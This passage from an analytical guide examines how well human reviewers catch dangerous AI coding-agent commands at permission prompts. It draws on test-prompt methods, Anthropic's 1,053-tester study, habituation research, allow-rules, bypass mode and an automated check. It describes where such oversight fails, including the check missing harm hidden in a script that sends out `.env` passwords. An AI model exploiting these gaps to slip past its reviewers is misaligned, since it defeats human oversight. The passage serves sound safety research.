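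In a real log, a colleague can also label each risky prompt, from its saved text, by whether the danger was visible. The danger would count as hidden in the invoice example and in the 31 cases of uninformative approval that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found among its user reports. If reviewers refuse 20% of requests with a visible danger and 2% of those with a hidden one, they are reading the prompts, and the team should change what the prompts show. If they refuse 2% of both, they may not read a more informative prompt either, so the team should first look at how many prompts each person has to answer.

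## Testing reviewers with requests known to be dangerous

Risk labels on real requests are partly guesswork, but a team knows in advance which test prompts reviewers should refuse. If reviewers refuse 12 of 60 dangerous test prompts, their catch rate for dangers of that kind is 20%. The team can calculate this without knowing how often real requests are dangerous or how often reviewers refuse safe ones.

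### How to run a test

The safest method changes only the text on the screen. For example, when an agent asks to run `npm test`, the approval software holds the request and displays a prompt to upload the project's password file to an outside address. The harness never receives the upload command, so pressing Yes can't start it. The software records the answer and the time it took, tells the reviewer that the prompt was a test, and then shows the real request. Without this second prompt, the answer to the test would decide whether `npm test` runs, and the agent might stop work because the reviewer refused a different command.

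The reviewer needs to know about the test immediately after deciding. Someone who approved the upload may start changing passwords that never leaked, and someone who refused it may report an attack. Immediate notice also helps identify real dangers, because if a reviewer refuses an alarming request and no notice follows, the request was real and somebody should investigate it.

Before using a test prompt, the team should check that a few colleagues with time to read it properly would refuse it. The software should send each test at a random time and log how many prompts the reviewer had already answered. The team can use response times to identify reviewers who missed the danger because they didn't take the time to read the prompt.

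Measuring the false-refusal rate requires harmless requests that look like the dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares automated approval systems, pairs dangerous tasks with "safe twins", and the same design works for human reviewers. For example, a team could pair a command that deletes a user's home folder with one that deletes a temporary build folder. If reviewers refuse 8 of 60 dangerous requests and 2 of their 60 twins, they can tell some dangerous requests from safe ones. If they refuse 7 of the twins, they are probably reacting to words like "delete".

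Interception can fail, so test actions that would also do little damage if they ran are better. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that financial firms use proposed actions that are benign but materially incorrect. But reviewers who catch wrong figures may still miss a leak, so a team that wants to know whether reviewers catch leaks has to show them a request that would cause one.

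### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported the largest published test of this kind in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, which they did in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could not do any damage.

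Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the check had allowed. It follows that the person and the check both caught 137 commands (143 − 6), and that neither caught 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

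| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review after this check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943 and the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

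Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation and tiredness could explain this drop, but so could differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may be over-represented in the late results. Assigning the position of the dangerous prompt at random would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so. It also doesn't say how many testers answered 50 prompts. Even if only 100 did, a 5% rate would have a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, still below 17%.

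### How far the 13.6% can be generalised

A tester working in a research vendor's temporary environment could notice that a command deletes everything and reasonably decide that it doesn't matter. Most practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more lenient in isolated settings. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore have been informed decisions rather than lapses of attention. Developers with their own code and customers' data at stake would probably refuse more often.

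Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real dangers don't show in a command's text. The command had also replaced a request that belonged to the task, so it may have looked out of place. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prompt can fail to stop most people even when the danger is visible, but weak evidence for any particular catch rate in a company's own repositories.

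Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product, and its post doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the commands resembled the dangers Anthropic built the check to block. Anthropic also calls the participants professional testers in the text but developers in a chart caption. Their experience with shell commands could greatly affect the result.

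The choice of commands affects the check's score at least as much as it affects the testers' scores. On one set of dangerous tasks in *Shall We Approve?*, auto mode's check blocked few harmful commands, and more than 60% of the tasks ended in harm. The paper proposes a competing system, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. It attributes the misses to harm that isn't visible in a command's text, which people would presumably miss too. In one example, the command runs a script from the repository, and the script tries to send out the contents of `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords.

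Anthropic published no false-refusal rate for the testers. The nearest substitute is the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. With that figure, d′, which measures how well reviewers separate harmful requests from harmless ones, is:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

This is below the 1.3 for the conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and the 1.8 for Yan's participants, but it is a rough estimate. The 3% comes from different people doing their own work, and it includes any harmful requests they refused. d′ would be 1.2 if the testers refused 1% of harmless requests and 0.2 if they refused 10%.

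The fall during the session is also hard to interpret without the false-refusal rate. If testers refused 3% of harmless requests throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they became much worse at recognising danger. But if their false-refusal rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9, and they simply became less willing to refuse anything. Dangerous commands would run in either case, but a clearer prompt might help people who no longer notice danger, whereas people who have stopped refusing may need fewer prompts.

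### Independent evidence

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded to the announcement on his blog in August 2026. He agreed that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for "more independent confirmation" of another result in the same post, that none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The tester study needs independent confirmation too, because its central number comes only from the company's own experiment.

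Nobody appears to have published a replication by late 2026. Outside researchers have mostly tested the automated check instead of the people. For example, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. Its results can't confirm or refute the 13.6%.

The nearest independent comparison for people is an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers with a conventional prompt caught 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. Differences between the set-ups could explain the gap. The volunteers only had to approve or deny requests. They had two practice rounds and answered just 12 prompts, so they had little time to form a habit. Half of those prompts were harmful, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command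 during a coding session.

### Why rare dangers are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The best-known demonstration is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), which used a task that imitated baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe and others later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013).

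Experts doing their normal work also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in sessions where half the cases had cancer, and they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than were missed in the ordinary workload.

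Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another explanation, in which people press "absent" so often that they begin to press it before they have finished looking, a habit that closely resembles approving requests by reflex.

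Judging a command is different from finding a knife in a picture, so the size of the effect may differ for reviewers. If they also miss a larger share of dangerous requests when such requests are rare, as they are in ordinary work, a test with many dangerous requests will give a higher catch rate than reviewers normally achieve.

Frequent test prompts can produce the same distortion. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T among similar shapes. In the control condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In other conditions, the researchers added either 50 displays that all contained a T or a block in which half did, and told participants the right answer after each. Participants in these conditions found more of the Ts in the original displays. Spreading the 50 displays through the task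 raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. A later experiment in the series suggested that people found more targets mainly because they came to expect more, although feedback also helped.

The students improved mainly on targets that resembled the inserted ones. A team that always tests with deletions may therefore teach its reviewers to notice deletions without learning whether they would notice leaks. The improvement can also outlast the tests. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners checked five sets of bags and found more weapons in the fourth, where weapons were common. They kept some of that improvement in the fifth, where weapons were rare again. After a burst of tests, reviewers will probably look unusually careful for a while.

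If the tests continue, greater vigilance is useful because reviewers also catch more real dangers. But the evidence for using tests this way is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Teams should keep tests rare if they want an accurate measurement, and treat the scores as training results if they use the tests to train reviewers.

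### How many test prompts a team needs

Rare tests produce data slowly. The 95% interval around a measured catch rate *p* from *n* test prompts extends roughly this far on each side:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For Anthropic's experiment, this gives about 2 percentage points. The approximation is poor for small samples, so the intervals below use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate.

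| Test prompts | Refused | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15.0% | 5% to 36% |
| 60 | 8 | 13.3% | 7% to 24% |
| 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 9% to 19% |
| 1,053 | 143 | 13.6% | 11.6% to 15.8% |

Sixty test prompts are enough to show that reviewers miss most of the dangers in the test, but too few to show whether a new prompt design has raised the catch rate from 13% to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that change, a team would need roughly 500 test prompts with each design. Detecting a fall as large as the one Anthropic reported, from 17% to 5%, would take only about 100 test prompts early in sessions and 100 late.

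Suppose 20 people each answer 50 prompts a day. With one test in every 500 prompts, the team runs two tests a day and needs 30 working days to collect 60. Matching Anthropic's sample at that rate would take about two years. With one test in every 50 prompts, collecting 60 takes three days, but reviewers see far more dangerous requests than usual. If 0.2% of real prompts are harmful, one test in 500 raises the share of dangerous-looking requests to about 0.4%, and one in 50 raises it to about 2.2%.

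A reasonable compromise is to start slowly and pool the whole team's results for a quarter or longer. The team can also check its own data for a testing effect. If reviewers catch many more dangers in their tenth test than in their first, the first tests are the better guide to how they behaved before testing began. Anthropic avoided the problem by giving each tester only one dangerous prompt, but that takes a large research panel, which a small company can't easily assemble.

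As with refusals of real requests, one person's answers aren't independent of each other, so 60 tests spread across 10 people give less information about the team than one test for each of 60 people.

### Airport baggage screening

Airports have for years tested screeners during live work with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system gives feedback when the screener responds. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that many countries require it, partly because real threats are too rare to keep screeners practised or to show how well they perform. They report that screeners typically detect about 80% to 90% of the projected threats, including 88% at the airport they studied.

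Those scores overstate performance if screeners recognise the fake image instead of the weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correction for the number of missed threats in the sample, 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and some were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs better images. *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, so good scores on projected images don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

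Reviewers can also recognise test prompts by a short delay before they appear, a missing description or a command unrelated to the task. After each test, the team can ask reviewers whether they suspected it. If many did, the catch rate partly measures how well people recognise tests.

GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration uses the results. Airport managers check each screener's score every month and send screeners who fall below a target for retraining. Headquarters may replace test images that nearly everyone spots with harder ones, and may re-examine images that many people miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. Test commands in approval software need the same upkeep, because reviewers who share an office will soon recognise one that never changes.

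GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because TSA had switched off the projected images on some new machines due to a software problem. A team should therefore compare the number of tests its software displayed with the number scheduled.

TSA's other testing programmes show that results can depend heavily on who runs the test. Pass rates in its annual certification dipped in 2010, when TSA employees took over scoring from an outside contractor. Officials told GAO that the new evaluators were less flexible. GAO also reports that TSA judged pass rates unreliable in one of its undercover programmes, in which people tried to carry banned items through checkpoints. For approval prompts, somebody outside the reviewed team should write the test requests and decide in advance what counts as catching one. Otherwise a dismissed prompt, or an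 approval followed by an interruption, could count as a success one month and a failure the next.

### Consent and fairness to staff

A surprise test is an experiment on employees that briefly deceives them. Reviewers should agree to the programme before it begins, and know who will see the results and what happens if they miss a dangerous request. They don't need to know when a test will appear. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and Hossain and colleagues got informed consent from their volunteers. Announcing the programme may make people more careful, but if the announcement stays in place, it affects every later month alike, so the team can still compare months.

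Each reviewer sees too few tests for an individual score to be reliable. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day, with one test in 500, sees about 25 tests a year. If they catch 3, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. A pass mark would also be unreliable. If a company required reviewers to catch at least four out of five tests, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would still fail about 26% of the time. The results should therefore guide decisions about the team and its prompts, not about one person's pay or job.

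Punishing misses would also encourage people to refuse anything unusual. They would catch more dangerous requests but also refuse more of the safe twins, which would block useful work. Testing causes strain even without the threat of punishment. TSA staff complained that parts of their annual certification caused unnecessary anxiety that affected their performance. In response, TSA split the exam into quarterly parts and allowed up to two practice runs before scoring practical skills. Pass rates then improved, according to GAO, although practice may have made the exam easier as well as less stressful.

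Test results can change who is responsible for a later accident. An employer might use a reviewer's missed tests as proof of carelessness, which would strengthen the crumple zone that Elish describes. But the same records would show that the employer knew its reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. If it kept relying on their approval without changing the prompts or the agent's permissions, it would bear much of the responsibility.

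## How approval changes as users gain experience

Reviewers' habits change with practice, so a catch rate measured in their first month may no longer hold by their twelfth. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands even within a single session. Over months, a team is more likely to see the change in a rising approval rate. Before explaining the rise, the team needs to check that the same people are approving more.

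Suppose 20 experienced developers approve 98% of their prompts, and the company hires 20 newcomers who answer the same number of prompts and approve 90%. The team's approval rate falls to 94%, although nobody's own rate has changed. If everyone's rate then rose by one percentage point, the team's rate would be 95%, and the team would still look more careful than before the hiring.

Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. If approval habits vary in the same way, a change in the mix of users could easily affect the overall approval rate more than changes in individual users' habits.

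### Following the same people

To avoid this problem, the team can compare each person with themselves. For everyone who has answered at least, say, 100 prompts, it splits the answers chronologically into two halves and subtracts the early approval rate from the late one. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these shifts by size and compares the upward ones with the downward ones, helps show whether chance could explain the result. To see the change in more detail, the team can divide each person's answers into tenths (deciles) instead, so that everyone contributes to every tenth.

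The work users give agents may also change as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so these figures describe a changing population rather than how individuals developed. A single developer's work could shift in the same way, so the team should compare early and late answers to the same type of approval request.

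Users also gain experience over the same period in which the agent changes. A developer who answers 20 prompts a day may reach the 500th at about the time the agent gets a new model, and that developer's record alone can't show whether experience or the new model changed their approval rate. The team needs to compare people who started at different times. If those who joined in March and those who joined in June both approve more after about 500 prompts, experience is the likelier cause. If both groups change in the week of a new release, the cause is more likely the change to the agent.

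### Three explanations for rising approval

Habituation, justified trust and workload would each raise the approval rate. Habituated users stop examining requests that look familiar. Users with justified trust approve more because the agent makes fewer bad requests, or because they have learned that its requests are usually good. Overworked users approve requests to clear them. In the approval-rate formula, a better agent lowers the base rate of bad requests and gives people fewer reasons to refuse harmless ones. With habituation or overwork, the requests stay the same and people refuse fewer of them, both bad and harmless.

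Trust can justify less checking as well as more approval. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, someone who has seen *n* harmless requests in a row, and knows nothing else, should estimate a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next one is harmful. After 50 harmless requests, that is about 2%. Suppose reading a request takes 30 seconds and a mistake takes 20 minutes to fix. Even if reading catches every mistake, it saves an average of only 23 seconds, so skipping it is reasonable. If the mistake would take a working day to fix, reading saves an average of about nine minutes. The same record can therefore justify approving a file edit unread but not an upload, and 50 harmless edits are poor evidence about uploads.

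The three explanations predict different things about the same person:

| | Habituation | Justified trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rises with | Similar prompts already answered | The agent's record of good requests | Prompts and other work waiting |
| Risky or unfamiliar requests | Less careful review than before | Careful review continues | Less careful review when busy |
| After a week off | Care partly returns | No change | Care returns if the backlog has gone |
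| Damage per approved action | Rises if the agent is unchanged | Steady or falling | Rises in busy periods |

Several of these can be true of one person, and a team can only distinguish them if it measures more than the approval rate.

### 400 reviewers of agent-written code

No published study appears to follow individuals' answers to approval prompts over months. The closest evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a reviewer can approve before they become part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews, made over seven months of 2025, of pull requests that coding agents wrote for public GitHub projects. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least 10 such pull requests.

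Approval rose from 27.9% in reviewers' first decile of experience to 42.4% in their last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Among reviews that either approved or requested changes, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%. The starting rate of 27.9% is far below the 97% for permission prompts, partly because a GitHub reviewer can also comment without deciding.

The 14.5-point rise compares the earliest and latest reviews. Between the early and late halves of the record, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. These individual results are unreliable because the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, or about eight in each half. With that few reviews, someone with a constant approval rate of one in three would show shifts with a standard deviation of about 23 points by chance alone,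 and the observed standard deviation was 25 points. The average rise is well beyond chance, but there are too few reviews per person to tell which reviewers changed.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer inline comments per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79. Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly moved wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than trust does, since reviewers who merely trusted the agent more would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

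That argument is weaker than it looks, because trust is also a reason to inspect less, as the calculation above shows. Better code would also get fewer comments from an equally careful reviewer. And a reviewer who approves usually has less to object to than one who only comments, so some of the link between approval and comments would exist whatever the cause.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This supports the workload explanation, since a growing backlog would delay reviews. But reviews that took longer were barely more likely to end in approval, and the difference could be chance, so the data don't show that the backlog caused the approvals. Most of those hours were probably waiting time, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading.

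Yu and colleagues then tested other explanations using 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' code about 10 points more often. This counts against reviewers having become more lenient overall. It also counts against workload as the whole explanation, because overworked reviewers should have approved more of both kinds of code. The pattern is consistent with both habituation to agents' code and justified trust in it.

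This comparison is limited, however, because only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human-written code had also reviewed agents' code, and too few had enough reviews in both periods to show how individual reviewers changed. Teams may also have started giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones for people, which would produce both trends even if no reviewer had changed. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but that doesn't rule out easier tasks, because small changes can be difficult too.

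Yu and colleagues fitted a model to each of 343 reviewers to separate the effects of experience and date. Approval rose with the number of reviews done for 65% of reviewers, while the date had little effect. This favours habituation, or trust that builds with experience, over a steady improvement in agents, which would have affected all reviewers at the same time. But for anyone who reviewed at a regular pace, the number of reviews rose almost steadily with the date, so the model could hardly separate the two effects.

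Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than one agent's code, but the agents also received updates during 2025, so the similar rises could reflect similar improvements. Among all repeat reviewers, however, approval rose 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's rise was clearly above zero.

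Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits best, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The study shows that people who keep reviewing agents' code approve more of it, but not whether they also let more faults through.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether the comments in the same reviews got worse. They measured the variety of the vocabulary, its information content, references to specific code, and whether a comment asked for something to be done. None of the four declined steadily, and comments averaged about 17.5 words in both the first and last deciles. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments did not become vaguer, which is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers had stopped thinking. Approval rose gradually,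 and a straight line fitted the rise better than a model with sudden steps. A team that waits for a sharp jump in approval before it investigates will probably start too late.

The follow-up found that each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than random reordering would produce. But people's comments also change when they review different code, so this difference doesn't show that reviewers became less careful. The follow-up shares its data and two of its researchers with the original study, so it isn't an independent replication.

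Habituation could be stronger with approval prompts than with pull requests. A developer may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon, whereas the median reviewer in this study did 17 reviews in seven months.

### What practitioners say changed

In interviews that Salerno and colleagues conducted between June and August 2026, one practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another said that being asked every time defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. These descriptions fit habituation, though so many interruptions also add to workload.

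Interviewees also described reviewing less under time pressure. One often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another, with three hours to deliver, would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. The effect of time pressure should fade after the deadline, while habituation should persist, so a team can look for the difference by comparing the same person's answers to approval requests in the days before and after a release.

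Two interviewees said they became more willing to grant permission as they gained experience with particular agents or models, and 31.8% of survey respondents said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee, however, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

These are recollections, and people who say they approve more because the agent earned their trust may prefer that explanation to admitting they were bored. The interviews are still useful because they show that all three causes are real, and that one team's approval rate may rise because of a combination of them.

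### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without asking for approval. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions ran about 20% of them with fully automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

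Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it runs and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because a person watching the whole task can notice problems that aren't visible in any single prompt. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, for example, an agent copied invoice rows into a harmless-looking report. Supervision could therefore improve even as the number of prompts falls.

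Anthropic published separate curves for automatic approval and interruption, so the figures don't show that the same people who approve automatically also interrupt more. Developers who kept the prompts may have made many of the extra interruptions, while those who turned the prompts off rarely looked. A team can test the monitoring explanation by counting interruptions only in sessions with automatic approval, and by checking whether individual users interrupt more after they switch to it.

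The curves also compare users with different amounts of experience instead of following the same users over time. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have left before they reached 750. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default for new users, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never wanted.

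The Decoder's news article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical summary, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns ended without an interruption. The survey by Wu and colleagues also offers little evidence that people make up for autonomy with other checks. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and none of 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a reliable link. However, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The survey can't show how any of this changes as a person gains experience.

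None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists for interruptions is stopping a dangerous action. Besides the missing context and slowness mentioned earlier, they are that the user had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately. It also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

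Refusing an action at a prompt stops it before it starts, but an interruption may come too late, for example after the agent has sent an email. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and in the sessions studied for Anthropic's June report, each user message led to about 10 actions on average. That is roughly one action every four or five seconds. A person can follow the general direction of the work at that speed, but probably can't judge each command before it finishes.

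Fewer interruptions can be a good sign too. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests their trust was justified, although Anthropic used its own model to judge which sessions succeeded. As with refusals, the team should therefore read a sample of interruptions, count those that stopped a harmful action, and note whether the action had already run.

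Some human oversight moves into the conversation. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 11% of a sample of the times it stopped itself, it was seeking approval or confirmation before acting. If the agent asks for approval in an ordinary message and the user replies "go ahead", the log may not record a permission decision.

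### What broad allow-rules remove from the log

Users can also stop seeing prompts by creating allow-rules. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. These percentages seem to refer to all users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If they refer only to users with a rule, about a quarter of all users had a broad one.

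A developer who is tired of approving a Python test script may allow every command that starts with `python`. This interpreter rule is broader than it looks because it permits nearly anything the agent can write as a program, such as deleting files, reading passwords or sending data to a website. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command.

Users could also skip the prompts more directly. According to the same post, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% combines a minor exemption with a much broader one, since "don't ask again" may cover only `npm test`.

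Once a rule covers a command, the team has no refusal to count, no approval latency and no displayed text to examine.

The catch rate can stay the same while protection collapses, because it covers only the requests that people see:

share of harmful actions refused = share that reach a prompt × catch rate

Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful shell commands over several months. A developer reviews all of them and refuses 10, then lets all Python commands run without approval. If 14 of the next 20 harmful commands run through Python, the developer reviews only the other 6 and refuses 3. The developer still catches 50% of the harmful commands they review, but the share of all harmful commands refused has fallen from 50% to 15%.

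When the least careful users switch to bypass mode, the approval rate falls because they no longer answer prompts. Suppose 100 developers answer equal numbers of prompts, and 40 of them approve 99.5% while the other 60 approve 95%, for an average of 96.8%. If the 40 switch to bypass mode, the team's approval rate falls to 95%. This looks like more careful review, although two fifths of the developers have stopped reviewing.

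People who stop answering prompts have no late half under the new setting, which also affects the comparison of early and late halves. A team should therefore keep each person in the analysis after they switch and record the shares of their actions that a person approved, a rule allowed and bypass mode let through. It should also log the date of each new rule. If someone saves a broad rule after a long run of one-second approvals, the rule probably continues the same habit but leaves no answers to examine.

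### When an automated check answers first

In August 2026, auto mode became the default on some Claude Code plans, which removed prompts for many people who had not chosen to remove them. Anthropic had introduced the mode as a research preview on March 24 and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless a setting or an unsupported model prevents it. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law are an exception, and their sessions start in manual mode by default.

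Auto mode approves file edits in the working directory and read-only actions without a prompt, and sends most other actions to the automated check. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way. A person sees a prompt in only a few situations:

- A rule that the user or organisation has set to "ask" covers the action.
- A tool's developer has marked the tool as needing a person's answer.
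- The agent uses a file tool to read outside its working directories for the first time.
- The check has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions.

The remaining prompts are therefore very different from the old ones, and the approval rate can rise or fall even when a developer reviews just as carefully as before. Suppose two developers each answered 1,000 prompts a month in manual mode and refused 30, an approval rate of 97%. After the change, the first has a rule that forces a prompt before every push and answers 40 prompts. This developer approves 39 routine pushes and refuses one prompt that followed repeated blocks, so the rate is 97.5%. The second has no such rule and answers only 10 prompts, all after repeated blocks. This developer refuses 4 of them, so the rate is 60%.

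If the first developer's agent finds an acceptable alternative after each block, no refusals remain. Prompts fall from 1,000 to 39 and the approval rate rises from 97% to 100% because the check stops the doubtful requests before they reach a person. A team that saw only these numbers might wrongly suspect that the developer had given up reviewing.

Prompts that follow repeated blocks are also hard to judge. The check flagged the actions behind them as dangerous, so a larger share should be harmful than in ordinary use. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks information about the user's systems. A developer who approves most of these prompts may be correcting false alarms, so the team needs to read them to tell whether the approvals were careless.

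Auto mode partly reverses the effect of broad allow-rules. While it is on, it suspends rules that let any code run, such as those for Python, but keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. A user with a Python rule gains an automated check on commands that previously ran without one, while a user who read every prompt carefully has their own review replaced by the automated check. The number of prompts may fall sharply for the careful reader and hardly at all for someone whose rules had already removed most of them, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of lost oversight.

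Users now give some approvals outside the ordinary permission prompts. When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and start auto mode in one answer, which may precede dozens of actions that nobody reviews separately. Users can also approve a blocked action from a list of recent blocks, or tell the agent in the conversation that the action is allowed. That message has to name the specific danger, such as the branch that the agent may overwrite. A team that counts only answers to ordinary prompts may miss these decisions, including some of the most important ones.

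People who remain in manual mode can no longer be fairly compared with users from before August. Many chose a mode with more interruptions, perhaps because they are cautious or handle sensitive systems, and for others an administrator made the choice. If their approval rate is lower than last year's average, the difference may only reflect who stayed. The harm rates that Anthropic reports for the two modes are hard to compare for the same reason.

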